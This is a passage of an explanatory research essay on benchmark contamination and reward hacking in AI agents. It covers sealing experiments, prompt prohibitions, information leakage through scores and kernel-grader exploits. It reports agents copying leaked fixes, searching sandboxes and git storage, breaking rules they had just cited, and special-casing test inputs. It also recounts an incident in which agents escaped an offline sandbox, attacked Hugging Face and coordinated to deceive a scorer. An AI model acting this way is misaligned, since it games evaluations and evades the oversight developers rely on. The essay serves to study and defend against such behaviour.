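Searching online isn't always clearly cheating, either. Adams and colleagues describe a task on path tracing, a technique for rendering images, in which an agent found a similar program on its author's website and used it as inspiration. Programmers normally look for solved problems that resemble new ones, and the team chose not to dismiss this as cheating.

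The last kind of leak doesn't require the model to have access to anything during the test. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a bug report and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code or even a list of files. The highest accuracy was 76 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53 per cent on bug reports from two popular projects outside the benchmark.

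That difference could mean that the models remembered particular fixes, or only that they knew some projects better than others. Within the same projects, the models did best on the Verified tasks, worse on other SWE-bench tasks and worst on bug reports written after the benchmark came out. Familiarity with a project should help with all three groups, so the decline suggests that the models remembered some of the benchmark's tasks.

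A model that can name the right file may still not know the fix. In a second test, the researchers deleted whole functions and asked models to rewrite them. The rewritten code shared more five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) with the original on SWE-bench Verified than on comparable benchmarks. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers did not estimate how many passes depended on memory.

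### What sealing does to scores

Closing a leak and rerunning the same benchmark creates a natural experiment, because the policy's access changes while the grader stays the same. Cursor did this by removing the project's history before the agent started and blocking the network, except for the sites that agents needed to install software. It restored the history only for scoring, so that the tests ran as usual.

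*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, describes a second comparison, from a September 2026 paper of the same name by Zheng and colleagues. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Pro before and after making the published fixes harder to find by removing the history, hiding answer files, blocking code-hosting sites and disguising task names.

| Model | Benchmark | Open (%) | Sealed (%) | Change (points) | Source |
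|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | SWE-bench Pro | 78.8 | 57.3 | −21.5 | Daniel Vaughan's blog |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7 | 54.0 | −20.7 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1 | 73.0 | −14.1 | Jain |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 50.0 | 49.1 | −0.9 | Daniel Vaughan's blog |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2 | 82.0 | −9.1 | Jain |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2 | 71.6 | −7.5 | Jain |
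| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8 | 74.4 | −3.4 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3 | 76.1 | −0.3 | Jain |

Sealing barely changed some models' scores but lowered others by about 20 percentage points, so it also changed the models' ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 was 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 with open access and 4.5 points behind without it. On SWE-bench Pro, GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrank from 29 points to 8. NIST warns that a loophole in an evaluation penalises models that keep to the evaluator's intent.

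Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells Composer 2.5, which competes with the other models in its study, and recommends its own private benchmark as an alternative to the public ones. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop that Cursor measured.

Blocking the web could also have lowered scores by taking away documentation that agents use legitimately. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on each benchmark, which suggests that this effect was small. It may have been larger for newer models if they rely more on documentation.

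### More retrieval than the scores reveal

In Cursor's audit, an agent read 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it in 63 per cent of the successful runs. Sealing alone cannot show how often this happens. Jain reports no comparison between the agent's verdicts and those of human readers.

This is a much larger effect than the 14-point drop might suggest. Suppose *p* is the pass rate with open access, *c* the share of those passes that used a retrieved answer, and *u* the share of the retrieved passes that the model could not have achieved honestly. If sealing has no other effect, then

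drop in score = p × c × u

For Opus 4.8, *p* is 87.1, *c* is 0.63 and the drop is 14.1, so *u* is about 0.26. The model passed about 55 of every 100 tasks with a retrieved fix, and it could apparently have solved about 41 of those 55 without one.

The estimate of *u* could be too high or too low. If sealing also removed legitimate help, the true *u* is even smaller. If the model remembered some fixes from pretraining, the sealed score overstates its problem-solving ability and the estimate is too low. Either way, Opus 4.8 seems to have looked up many answers that it did not need. The simplified model of copying and solving predicts the greatest pressure to copy on hard tasks, but a finished model may also copy on easy ones if copying takes less work.

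GLM-5.2 may have depended more heavily on what it found. According to Daniel Vaughan's blog, it opened local answer files in 103 of the 731 tasks and obtained answers over the network in 49. If few tasks fall in both groups, together they cover about 150 tasks, which is close to the 157-task drop in its total after sealing. The comparison is rough because the blog gives no similar count for the version history and doesn't specify how many of these roughly 150 tasks GLM-5.2 passed.

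If a model's score barely changes when a benchmark is sealed, that is only weak evidence that the model does not cheat. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 scored almost as well after the coding benchmarks were sealed, but Kouremetis and colleagues found that both models looked for answers when attempting cybersecurity challenges. Without instructions against it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for answers in 22 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 30 per cent. Their coding scores may have held steady because they searched less on those tasks, searched without success, or retrieved answers to problems they could solve anyway.

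Jain notes that agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping, so the size of the gap depends on the instructions as well as the model.

### After the environment is sealed

*Coding or Cheating?* tested models on unseen problems in an environment with no leaks. Nearly every model searched for the answer, although searching could not help. Agents typically began with the project's history. Some went on to inspect the version-control system's underlying storage, or searched the whole computer for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. Models differed in how often and how far they searched, but the attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems.

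Sealing the reference therefore keeps the agent from finding it but does not stop the agent from looking. Failed searches earn no reward, so they don't show up in the pass rate, and a developer has to read the record of the agent's actions to notice them. If the same agent later works in an environment with a leak, it will probably find the leak.

The paper argues that models learned this behaviour as a shortcut during reinforcement learning in leaky environments, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. Evidence from Qwen3-Coder-Next fits this explanation, because the model's attempts to reach published fixes increased during training. But tests of finished models cannot establish where a behaviour came from. Programmers also look through a project's history for legitimate reasons, such as finding out why somebody wrote a line of code. A model could have learned to do the same from people,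 and then done it more often when it was stuck.

The pattern also differs from the one in Cursor's audit, where Opus 4.8 retrieved answers to many problems it was able to solve. One explanation is that with open access, a fix is often one search away, which can be less work than solving even an easy problem. In a sealed environment, the easy searches fail, so only an agent with no better option has a reason to keep searching.

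The isolation meant to keep a reference hidden can also fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, where they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers to the evaluation (*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

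Benchmark answers are often available on Hugging Face. NIST cites an earlier finding by the evaluation company Scale AI that models with search tools were looking up benchmark answers, and that blocking Hugging Face lowered their performance by about 15 per cent. Such a block is enough for most agents, but agents that are good at breaking into computers may be able to escape the sandbox and reach the reference.

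### Is it enough to forbid looking?

A developer can tell the agent not to use its access instead of removing it. Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, tested how well this works with 22 models and 23 capture-the-flag challenges. In each one, the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and recover a secret string called the flag. The flag is the reference, because the grader checks the agent's answer against it.

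The agents could search the web, where people had published solutions to these challenges, and look for the flag in their own sandbox. Both routes stayed open throughout, and only the instructions changed. A judge model and a pattern-matching program checked every attempt for cheating, and a person settled any remaining disputes.

| Instructions | Attempts that involved cheating | Passes with cheating | Passes without cheating |
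|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 78 | 132 |
| Cheating forbidden | 18.6% | 30 | 174 |
| Specific acts forbidden, with a threat of automatic failure | 8.5% | 11 | 174 |

The middle row leaves out Grok 4.20, which ended most of its attempts without doing anything.

The instructions clearly reduced cheating, but the first row is open to dispute because nothing in that condition prohibited a web search, so an agent might reasonably have thought it was allowed to look up a solution. The prompt in the last row removed that ambiguity by listing each forbidden act, yet eight models still got some passes by cheating. In seven cases, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

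Prohibiting cheating also worked better against some leaks than others. Attempts that used the web to cheat fell from 161 to 25 between the mildest and strictest prompts, while attempts that searched the sandbox rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched their sandboxes only after reading the strictest prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues think the prompts may have redirected some cheating from the web to the sandbox, although an increase of five is small and each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt.

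Honest passes rose by 42 between the first and last rows, while passes with cheating fell by 67. Models therefore seem to have been able to solve many of the challenges they cheated on without cheating, as Opus 4.8 apparently was on SWE-bench Pro. Here, for example, Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges without a prohibition, 11 of them by cheating. With the milder prohibition it passed 20, none by cheating.

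Other models responded much less to instructions not to cheat. Qwen3 Coder Next cheated in 17.4 per cent of attempts under each of the three prompts. In METR's older tests, o3 continued to plan reward hacks in most runs of one task after being told not to cheat. When METR asked o3 whether one of its hacking plans followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" all ten times, so it already knew what an instruction would have told it. When Adams and colleagues told a cheating-prone version of their model not to copy solutions from the web or the project's history, it cheated less often but didn't stop.

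None of these studies compares forbidding a model to read the reference with blocking its access on the same tasks. The closest comparison is in *ImpossibleBench*, where hiding the tests stopped almost all cheating and a strict prompt did not always do so. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, the number of tasks on which GLM-5.2 opened a local answer file fell from 103 to zero after the researchers hid those files, and risky network operations fell by 99.3 per cent. The success of blocking access depends on whether the developer has found every leak, while a prohibition depends on how reliably the model obeys, which varies widely.

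The prohibition leaves the web available for honest work. Adams and colleagues add that it makes the rules explicit, so a developer can fairly penalise an agent that breaks them. Developers can combine the two approaches by sealing the leaks they know about and forbidding the use of any they have missed.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

More recent models cheat at very different rates. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

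| Model | Runs that involved cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

These rates cover reward hacking in general, including tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries unrelated to a reference. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates therefore indicate how readily a model takes shortcuts, but not how often it would copy a leaked answer. They are also imprecise, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

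A low rate may also depend on whether the model detects that it is in a test. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an environment with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, although the two models have the same rate in Gray Swan's results.

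## Can a policy learn a hidden reference from its scores alone?

Even in a sealed environment, information about the reference can reach the policy through the score, which depends on the reference. If a grader rejects the answer 48, the stored answer is not 48. The policy may read such results during an attempt, or they may affect it only through training.

Information theory uses bits to measure how much a result can reveal. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a pass or fail carries at most one bit. Ma and colleagues' study of coding agents had 222 tests, and separate results for each would carry at most 222 bits. The number of tests passed has 223 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(223), or about 7.8 bits.

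Suppose each of 222 hidden tests expects either "yes" or "no". A policy that knows none of the answers submits a list of guesses and can try again.

| Feedback on each submission | Most it can reveal | Submissions needed to learn all the answers |
|---|---|---|
| A result for every test | 222 bits | 1 |
| The number of tests passed | 7.8 bits | At most 222, changing one guess at a time |
| Whether every test passed | 1 bit | About 2²²¹ on average |

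Most real tests have more than two possible outputs, so a failure reveals less about the correct one. If a policy returns IIII for `roman(4)` and fails, it can rule out IIII but still can't tell from the score that the answer is IV.

### Four options or a thousand numbers

Training usually scores several attempts at the same question together. Suppose a policy knows nothing about a question with four options and makes 16 independent guesses. The probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99 per cent, and on average four are right. If four are right, the mean score is 0.25, so a right guess has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.

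The update therefore favours the right option. In the simplified model of copying and solving, again with a step size of 0.1, the probability of the right option on this question would rise from 25 to 50 per cent after 11 rounds and to 99 per cent after 57. The policy would have learned the answer without reading it or learning why it is right.

Blind guessing is much less effective if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A search that never repeats a guess takes about 500 tries on average. Parallel attempts in training don't share their guesses, so they sometimes repeat them, and the average rises to 1,000. A round of 16 guesses includes the right number only 1.6 per cent of the time. In the other rounds, every guess scores zero and the policy learns nothing. If the grader replied "too high" or "too low", a policy that could read the replies would need at most ten guesses.

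In the blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, bledden tested the prediction that learning one of N values from right-or-wrong rewards takes a number of attempts proportional to N. The post reports that 60 training runs across three learning methods supported the theory. However, memorising a single number is much simpler than training a language model.

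A language model rarely guesses at random. If its reasoning narrows a thousand possible numbers to five candidates, the problem becomes much like a multiple-choice question. But if the model is confident in a wrong answer, it may never try the right one, even when there are only four options.

Scores can supply a lot of information over a whole training run. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article about an efficient way to fine-tune models, counts one bit per attempt. A run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, got at most 5.3 million bits from the 5.3 million attempts in its training.

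An answer key with 10,000 numbers from 0 to 999 contains about 100,000 bits, so 320,000 bits would be more than enough to hold it. But a result carries a full bit only when a pass and a fail are equally likely. A blind guess at a number almost always fails, so its result carries only about 0.011 bits on average. If every attempt were such a guess, the whole run would reveal at most about 3,700 bits, less than 4 per cent of the key.

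Scores reveal even less per token when tasks are long. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a pass-or-fail reward on such tasks can supply less than one bit per million tokens the model writes. It also warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model may learn.

### Guesses that earn rewards

Guessing can distort training even if the policy never sees the same question twice. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the probability that flawed reasoning still ends in the right choice as

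P(right choice, given flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the tendency of flawed reasoning to favour the right option anyway. The value of s is high when the wrong options are easy to eliminate.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6. The probability is 0.425 with four options and 0.35 with ten. If there are still four options but the wrong ones are more tempting, so that s falls to 0.2, the probability drops to 0.225.

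Guo and colleagues tested this by training models on two-option questions, where a blind guess is right half the time. When the wrong option was the one the model was least likely to choose, Qwen2-7B later scored 39.9 per cent on ten-option questions. When it was the one the model was most likely to choose, Qwen2-7B scored 47.0 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4 and 53.2 per cent, respectively. The quality of the wrong options therefore affects what a model learns even when the chance of a lucky guess stays the same.

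*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* describes an experiment on such "finite answer spaces" using AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 questions with eight attempts at each. The prompt did not reveal the answer, and the reward depended only on the chosen option. The researchers counted a correct choice as reward hacking if GPT-5 judged the reasoning materially flawed.

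The share of reward hacking reached 78.3 per cent by step 30. Accuracy rose sharply on the training questions but not on 230 test questions, where it was 45.6 per cent at an intermediate point and 44.3 per cent after further training. That drop is only three questions, so the result is better evidence that the model failed to improve than that it got worse.

Memorised answers probably don't explain this, because the model went through the training questions only once and couldn't later use what the scores had revealed about a particular question. It may instead have learned a pattern in the training set, such as which option was most often right. GPT-5 also applied a strict standard, under which an honest reasoning error that happened to lead to the right option counted as hacking.

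Removing the suspicious successes improved test accuracy. The researchers returned to the intermediate model, sampled new answers and kept the correct ones that their detection method classified as sound. The method compares how training on each response would change the model's weights. Further training on the selected answers produced a test accuracy of 53.5 per cent, compared with 48.3 per cent for a random selection of correct answers, so the choice of answers accounted for about five points of the gain.

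### Reusing a hidden test set

Data analysts face a similar problem when they check one idea after another against the same hidden data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst trying to predict one of two labels. The labels were random, so no method could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 variables, and kept variables that correlated with the labels in both sets. A predictor built from 500 of them scored over 63 per cent on the hidden examples, because the earlier checks had selected variables that matched those examples' labels by chance.

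Dwork and colleagues' solution, the **reusable holdout**, limits what each check reveals. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the analyst's result on the training data with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added. Each time this happens, it deducts one unit from a fixed budget, and it returns no more results once the budget runs out.

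With high probability, every answer then stays close to the true value for new data. The number of checks can be exponential in the number of hidden examples, as long as the number that expose overfitting is at most roughly quadratic.

Dwork and colleagues also use a counting argument to show why coarse feedback helps. After k bits of feedback, there are at most 2ᵏ possible feedback histories, so a given strategy can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next submissions. The risk of a misleading score is therefore at most 2ᵏ times the risk for a submission chosen in advance.

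Suppose there are 1,000 hidden examples. For a program chosen in advance, the probability that its hidden score is more than 10 points from its true success rate is at most

2 × exp(−2 × 0.1² × 1,000)

or about 4 in a billion. After 20 pass-or-fail results, the bound rises to 0.4 per cent. After 28 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, and a single report with 222 separate results could have the same effect at once. The bound describes the worst case, so passing it doesn't mean that overfitting has occurred.

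In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) study competitions in which a public leaderboard scores predictions against hidden labels. They describe an attack that needs no skill at prediction. A competitor submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that match more than half of the hidden labels, and takes a majority vote of those submissions on each label. Each one matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages.

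On an ordinary leaderboard with n hidden labels, this attack can inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(k/n) after k submissions. It still works when the leaderboard rounds scores modestly, such as to the nearest 1.6 percentage points with 4,000 hidden labels.

Blum and Hardt's **Ladder** reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The competitor therefore learns from most submissions only that they were not a clear improvement. With k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best score is at most proportional to (log(k)/n)^(1/3). Between 100 and 10,000 submissions, this bound grows by about a quarter, while the ordinary leaderboard's potential error grows tenfold. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, since the Ladder doesn't give accurate scores for weaker submissions.

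However, an ordinary leaderboard does not always lead to overfitting. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions, they found little overfitting in the original scores, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking.

### When the hidden tests are also the training signal

Both methods protect the accuracy of a measurement, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise its score against the reference. In Dwork and colleagues' setup, the analyst learns from a separate training set and uses the hidden data only for checks. When a policy trains repeatedly on the same tasks, the same answer key is used for both learning and checking. A memorised answer earns the full reward, even though it is useless on a new task.

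The mathematical guarantees also depend on having many hidden examples drawn at random. A mathematics question has one stored answer, and the Roman-numeral task has ten tests. With ten examples, the bound above is greater than 1 before the first submission. Developers also choose tests to cover unusual cases, so the tests are not a random sample.

The Ladder would remove much of the information that training needs, because if no attempt in a group clearly beats the previous best, every attempt receives the same score and all the advantages are zero.

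If each competitor has a separate Ladder, the Ladder's guarantee depends on nobody using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the hidden data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Sixteen parallel attempts, each with its own Ladder, would resemble 16 accounts whose results the next update combines. A single Ladder for all of them would avoid this problem but would not restore the missing scores.

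These worst-case bounds, however, allow for an analyst who chooses every submission to extract as much information about the reference as possible. A training update only makes attempts that happened to score well more likely, so the policy may learn far less about the reference than the bounds permit.

### Repeated submissions

An agent that can read its result and submit again is closer to the analyst in the theory, because it can choose each submission based on the last result. In *ImpossibleBench*, repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent and the average pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80 to 83 per cent.

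Agents in this comparison could read the tests throughout, so the increase in cheating does not show that they learned hidden answers from the feedback. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. When the tests are hidden, repeated submissions can reveal information about them. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions for this purpose.

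### Limiting what scores reveal

Fewer submissions give an agent fewer chances to infer the reference, and coarser results reveal less each time. Both measures also limit the feedback that agents use to fix honest mistakes, as Cuadron and Gupta's agents did, and coarser rewards can leave training without a signal on hard tasks.

A developer can limit what a model learns about its reward tests by using different tests for feedback. Chen and colleagues trained a model to revise its programs after a failed visible test, but based the reward on hidden tests whose results the model never read. The method raised the success rates of two 8-billion-parameter models by 9.0 and 6.2 points on a separate benchmark. The hidden tests still influence the model through training, but it can't use their results to plan its next submission.

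Fresh tasks address memorisation more directly, because what a model learns from the score on one answer is of little use if the question is never repeated. But the model can still be rewarded for guessing, as the single pass through AR-LSAT shows. For that reason, the Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 teams removed multiple-choice questions from training or rewrote them without options. Guo and colleagues instead kept the questions and replaced weak wrong options with more tempting ones. This raised average accuracy on medical benchmarks from 39.4 to 42.6 per cent for Qwen2-7B and from 48.6 to 51.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

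A developer with too few tasks to avoid repeating them can keep a random set of similar tasks out of training to see how much the policy has memorised. A score that rises on the repeated tasks but not on the reserved ones would be a warning sign, though the policy might have learned other patterns peculiar to the training set instead of memorising answers. The developer would also have to check the reserved tasks sparingly, because using their scores to choose between versions of the policy would gradually reveal those answers too.

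## When does the policy need to see the reference?

Some tasks require the policy to see the reference. A policy cannot summarise a document it has not read, or port a program or speed up a routine without seeing the original. On other tasks the reference could stay hidden, but the policy might then fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, or succeed too rarely to learn.

### References that define the task

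In KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics chips, the policy can read the reference for every task. It receives a working routine written with PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks, and must write a faster version in CUDA, a lower-level language for Nvidia chips. The original routine describes the task, supplies the correct outputs and sets the time to beat.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 180 such tasks. A kernel with wrong outputs scored 0, and a correct one scored

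0.3 + (running time of the original / running time of the new kernel)

A copy of the original is correct and equally fast, so it scores 1.3, while a genuine kernel that is correct but takes twice as long scores 0.8. A genuine kernel therefore scores higher than a copy only if it is faster than PyTorch. Before training, only 3 per cent of the model's runs on the test problems produced a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch, even with eight attempts per run.

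Baronio and colleagues found that models exploited this. Some programs copied the original routine or inherited its code. Others contained a broken kernel and fell back on the original routine when that kernel failed. A weaker 7-billion-parameter model hacked the reward and never learned the task.

The researchers let the policy read the original but restricted what it could submit. Rule-based checks scored programs 0 if they reused PyTorch's routines instead of doing the work in CUDA. With the checks in place, the share of test problems with at least one correct kernel in 16 runs rose from 56 to 82 per cent.

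A grader has to check more than whether a program contains a custom kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists programs that pass the original routine's result through a kernel that leaves it unchanged, run a kernel and ignore its output, define one and never call it, or put one in a branch that never executes. A grader could catch the unused kernels by disabling them and checking whether the output is still correct, as Ma and colleagues did with library code. That test would miss a kernel that only passes along the original routine's result, so the grader also has to block calls to that routine.

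A developer can also make copying less rewarding. *CUDA Agent* (2026) tells its agent to measure the original program before rewriting it, so the task includes reading that program. But a correct program earns the higher rewards only if it is more than 5 per cent faster than existing versions. A copy gets the lowest reward for correct work. That is still more than a wrong program gets, so a policy that cannot write a working kernel would gain by copying.

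Reading the reference can also make special-casing possible, because a KernelBench task includes the code that generates the test inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a ReLU task, which requires replacing negative numbers with zero and leaving the others unchanged. The generator produced only positive numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged if it had the test's dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216, and ran a genuine kernel otherwise. The program appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch, the largest speed-up in the benchmark. Test inputs of the same dimensions with some negative numbers would have exposed it.

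When the policy is porting a program, the simplest safeguard is to let it read the original while it works, then remove the original before the tests run so that the new program cannot call it.

Summaries are harder to protect from copying. Suppose a policy must summarise a report in 100 words, and the grader checks only whether the report supports each sentence. Copied sentences always pass, while a paraphrase might introduce a mistake, so the reward favours copying. A grader could penalise long runs of shared words, but not all overlap, because a good summary has to repeat names, dates and figures. It could also check whether the summary answers questions about the report's main points.

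### Tests that complete the specification

Tests sometimes contain requirements that the task description leaves out, as in the text-window task that Yao and colleagues audited. If a developer used such a hidden test as a reward, reasonable programs would earn nothing, while an attempt that guessed the expected value would earn the full reward. Training would then reinforce everything else in that attempt too.

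The best solution is to put the missing requirement in the description. When a developer cannot find every omission, showing the policy some of the tests is a useful compromise. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that even half the tests raised success rates considerably. But choosing the tests at random works poorly. Suppose the description of `roman` does not mention negative numbers, and two of the ten tests require an empty string for them. If the developer shows seven tests at random, the policy sees exactly one of those two only 47 per cent of the time. Otherwise it sees both, so no hidden test can reveal whether it special-cased them, or it sees neither and has to guess what to return for negative numbers.

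The developer can instead show the policy one test for each requirement and hold out another with a different input. For example, the policy might see the test for −1 but not the one for −7. A program that returns an empty string for every negative number passes both tests, but one that special-cases −1 fails the hidden one. This doesn't work for a requirement with only one possible input, such as the result for zero, so the description should state that kind of requirement.

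### Solutions revealed and then withdrawn

Developers sometimes reveal part of a solution on purpose because the policy would otherwise almost never earn a reward. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof once in 1,024 attempts. If it trains on groups of eight attempts, more than 99 per cent of the groups contain no success, and it learns nothing from them. If the prompt contains the first nine steps, the policy succeeds in half of its attempts.

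*One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review (Robert and Qader, August 2026), describes several methods that use such hints. In R3, the policy first receives most of the solution and writes only the end. Training then moves the starting point back until the policy writes the whole solution. Prefix-RFT also shortens the revealed part over time, while AdaBack adjusts it for each problem, revealing more where the policy still fails and less where it succeeds. The work on a fourth method, UFT, gives a theoretical reason for hints, which is that a weak model can need exponentially long to find a successful attempt without them.

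During these attempts the policy can read part of the reference, but it gains little by copying that part because the reward depends on the steps it must add. The hint must leave out the final answer, or the policy could earn the reward by copying. Withdrawing the hint gradually is also important. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the leaked answer stayed in the prompt throughout training, so the model never had to succeed without it.

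Hints cannot help a model that does not know how to use them. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave smaller models records of a stronger model's successful actions on customer-service and travel-planning tasks. One 8-billion-parameter model still never succeeded, so the researchers had to train it on worked examples before starting reinforcement learning.

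### A teacher that reads the solution

**On-policy self-distillation** keeps the solution away from the policy and gives it to a second copy of the same model, called the teacher. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the policy's own attempts. As Robert and Qader describe the standard version, the policy first attempts a problem without help. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, receives the problem and a reference solution. It writes nothing, but at each point in the policy's attempt it calculates how likely every possible next token would be. Training then moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

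L = (1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ p_T(v) × log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

where N is the number of tokens in the attempt, n is a position in it, and v runs over the model's vocabulary, about 150,000 tokens for the Qwen3 models. At each position, p_T(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v after reading the solution, and p_S(v) is the policy's probability without it. L is zero when the two agree everywhere. In practice, the method also caps each term so that no single token dominates.

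Suppose the policy has just written a line of algebra and gives "wait" a probability of 0.30 as the next token, while the teacher gives it 0.05. The update makes "wait" less likely. This is useful if the algebra was right and checking it would waste effort, but harmful if the policy needs the habit of checking its work.

The policy gets a full set of probabilities at every position rather than a single score per attempt, so the method can learn from one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem. A common form of reinforcement learning uses eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. Robert and Qader note that the saving is smaller than it looks, because each training step takes about twice as long. The richer signal also lets the solution influence the policy in many more ways, even though the policy never reads it.

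### Why the teacher's knowledge may not transfer

A teacher that always succeeds at a task can still fail to teach the policy anything. *PAST* (2026) proves this with an example. The task is to write a string of bits that are all the same, and the policy picks each bit at random. With ten bits, it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher knows the last bit of the policy's attempt and recommends that bit at every position, so it would succeed every time if it wrote its own string. But the policy can't predict the last bit from the earlier ones. Averaged over many attempts, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often. The policy already picks them equally often, so training changes nothing.

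Real solutions are more informative than an arbitrary bit, but they can cause a related problem. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that matching the teacher's probabilities lets the hidden solution influence the direction of every update. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), rewards are likely to rise quickly at first, while the useful part of the teacher's guidance dominates. Later, more of the remaining disagreement between teacher and policy is likely to come from the solution itself, and the policy can reduce it only by learning which answer goes with which problem. *CEPO* (2026) reports that two self-distillation methods ended up scoring lower than the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

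*Self-Distilled RLVR* addresses this problem by giving the teacher a smaller role. An ordinary right-or-wrong score determines whether an attempt becomes more or less likely, and the teacher sets only how much credit or blame each token receives. Tokens that look better given the solution gain more from a success and lose less from a failure.

### Does the solution itself help?

The strongest evidence of harm comes from thinking models, which write long reasoning before they answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-distillation made these models worse, by up to 17 per cent in relative terms. The harm grew with the amount of information withheld from the policy and was greatest when the models could write long responses. Using a larger model as the teacher improved the policy when the teacher worked without the solution,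 but giving the teacher the solution reversed the gain.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher that is given the answer has less reason to reconsider, so the policy learns to reconsider less. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, cast some doubt on this explanation. They found that the teacher discouraged words such as "wait" and "check" both in training that helped the policy and in training that harmed it. Relaxing the pressure on those words barely changed how often the policy used them. Their results depended more on the kind of attempt the teacher scored. With the same teacher and solutions, the policy improved when trained on short direct attempts but got worse when trained on long thinking attempts, although training on the long attempts also covered a smaller part of each response.

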